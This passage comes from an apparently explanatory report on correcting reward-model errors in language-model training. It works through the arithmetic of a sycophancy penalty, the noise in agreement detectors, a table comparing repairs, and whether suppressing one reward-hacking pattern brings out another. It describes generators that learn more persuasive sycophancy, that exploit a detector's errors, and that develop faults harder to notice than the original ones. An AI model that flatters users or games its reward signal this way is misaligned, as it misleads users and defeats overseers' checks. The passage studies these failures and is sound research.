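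$$m_1 = 0.99 + 0.01\,e^{8} \approx 30.8, \qquad m_0 = e^{2} \approx 7.4, \qquad \lambda^* = 0.25 \log\frac{30.8}{7.4} \approx 0.36.$$

Subtracting 0.36 points from each agreeing answer lowers the share of answers that agree from 81% back to 50%. At $\beta = 1$, where agreement falls anyway, the formula gives a penalty of zero.

Among the answers that agree, however, the share that are the type that scores 2 rises from 1% before training to 97% after training with the penalty. If those answers score highly because they flatter the user most persuasively, the generator is sycophantic as often as before, and its sycophancy is more effective.

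The penalty is also hard to estimate when a few high scores determine $m_1$. A sample of 64 agreeing answers would contain no high-scoring answers 53% of the time, and the estimated penalty would then be zero. Shapira and colleagues also think a separate penalty for each prompt is impractical at scale, so they propose a single $\lambda$ for all prompts that contain a false belief, which prevents growth on average but can allow it on some prompts.

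All this depends on detecting agreement and knowing that the user is wrong. The detector could be a language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the generator's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, since agreement can be implied or conveyed through a selective choice of facts, and that a generator trained against it may learn to exploit its errors. Suppose the detector in the example misses one agreeing answer in ten, and the missed answers score the same as other agreeing answers before the penalty. With the same penalty, missed answers grow from 5% to 18% of all answers, and total agreement rises to 57%.

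The researchers did not test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. It remains untested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### When suppressing one pattern brings out another

Repairs that target one known error pattern leave the others in place. The table lists what developers must know before applying each repair and whether anyone has tested it by training a generator.

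| Repair | What developers must know | Tested by training a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the latest outputs | Nothing about the pattern | Yes |
| RRM | Nothing, but reaches only features that don't depend on the prompt | Yes, with DPO |
| Crome | Which qualities should count | No, benchmarks and best-of-N |
| First sentences as failures | The kind of empty response | No, benchmarks |
| Importance weighting | Nothing about the pattern | Yes |
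| Noise-robust losses | The error rate | Yes, with math graders |
| ODIN | The feature, here length | Yes |
| CausalRM | Nothing about the pattern | Yes, with PPO |
| Lu and colleagues' prompt signal | Nothing, with the same limit as RRM | No, benchmarks and best-of-8 |
| Ensembles | Nothing about the pattern | Yes |
| Written principles | The pattern, for a specific rule | Yes |
| Smallest penalty | The pattern and how to detect it | No |

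The formula for the optimum shows when suppressing one pattern should bring out another, as Pang and colleagues conjecture. Suppose two patterns each start in 0.1% of outputs, never occur together, and each score 0.8 points higher than ordinary text. At $\beta = 0.1$, each reaches 43% of outputs. Removing the extra reward for one raises the other to 75%, so the share of bad text falls only from 86% to 75%. With ten such patterns, doing this for one lowers the share of bad text from 96.8% to 96.4%.

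If the second pattern leads by only 0.3 points, it reaches 2% after developers suppress the first. The conjecture therefore depends on whether a reward model has many errors of similar size or one much larger than the rest. The three translation runs don't show which is true, because each used a newly trained reward model, and there may have been no single model with all three errors.

Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, which made answers shorter but less accurate, is closer to a direct test. As Pang and colleagues had feared, the new fault was harder to notice than the original one, because a developer who measured only length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.
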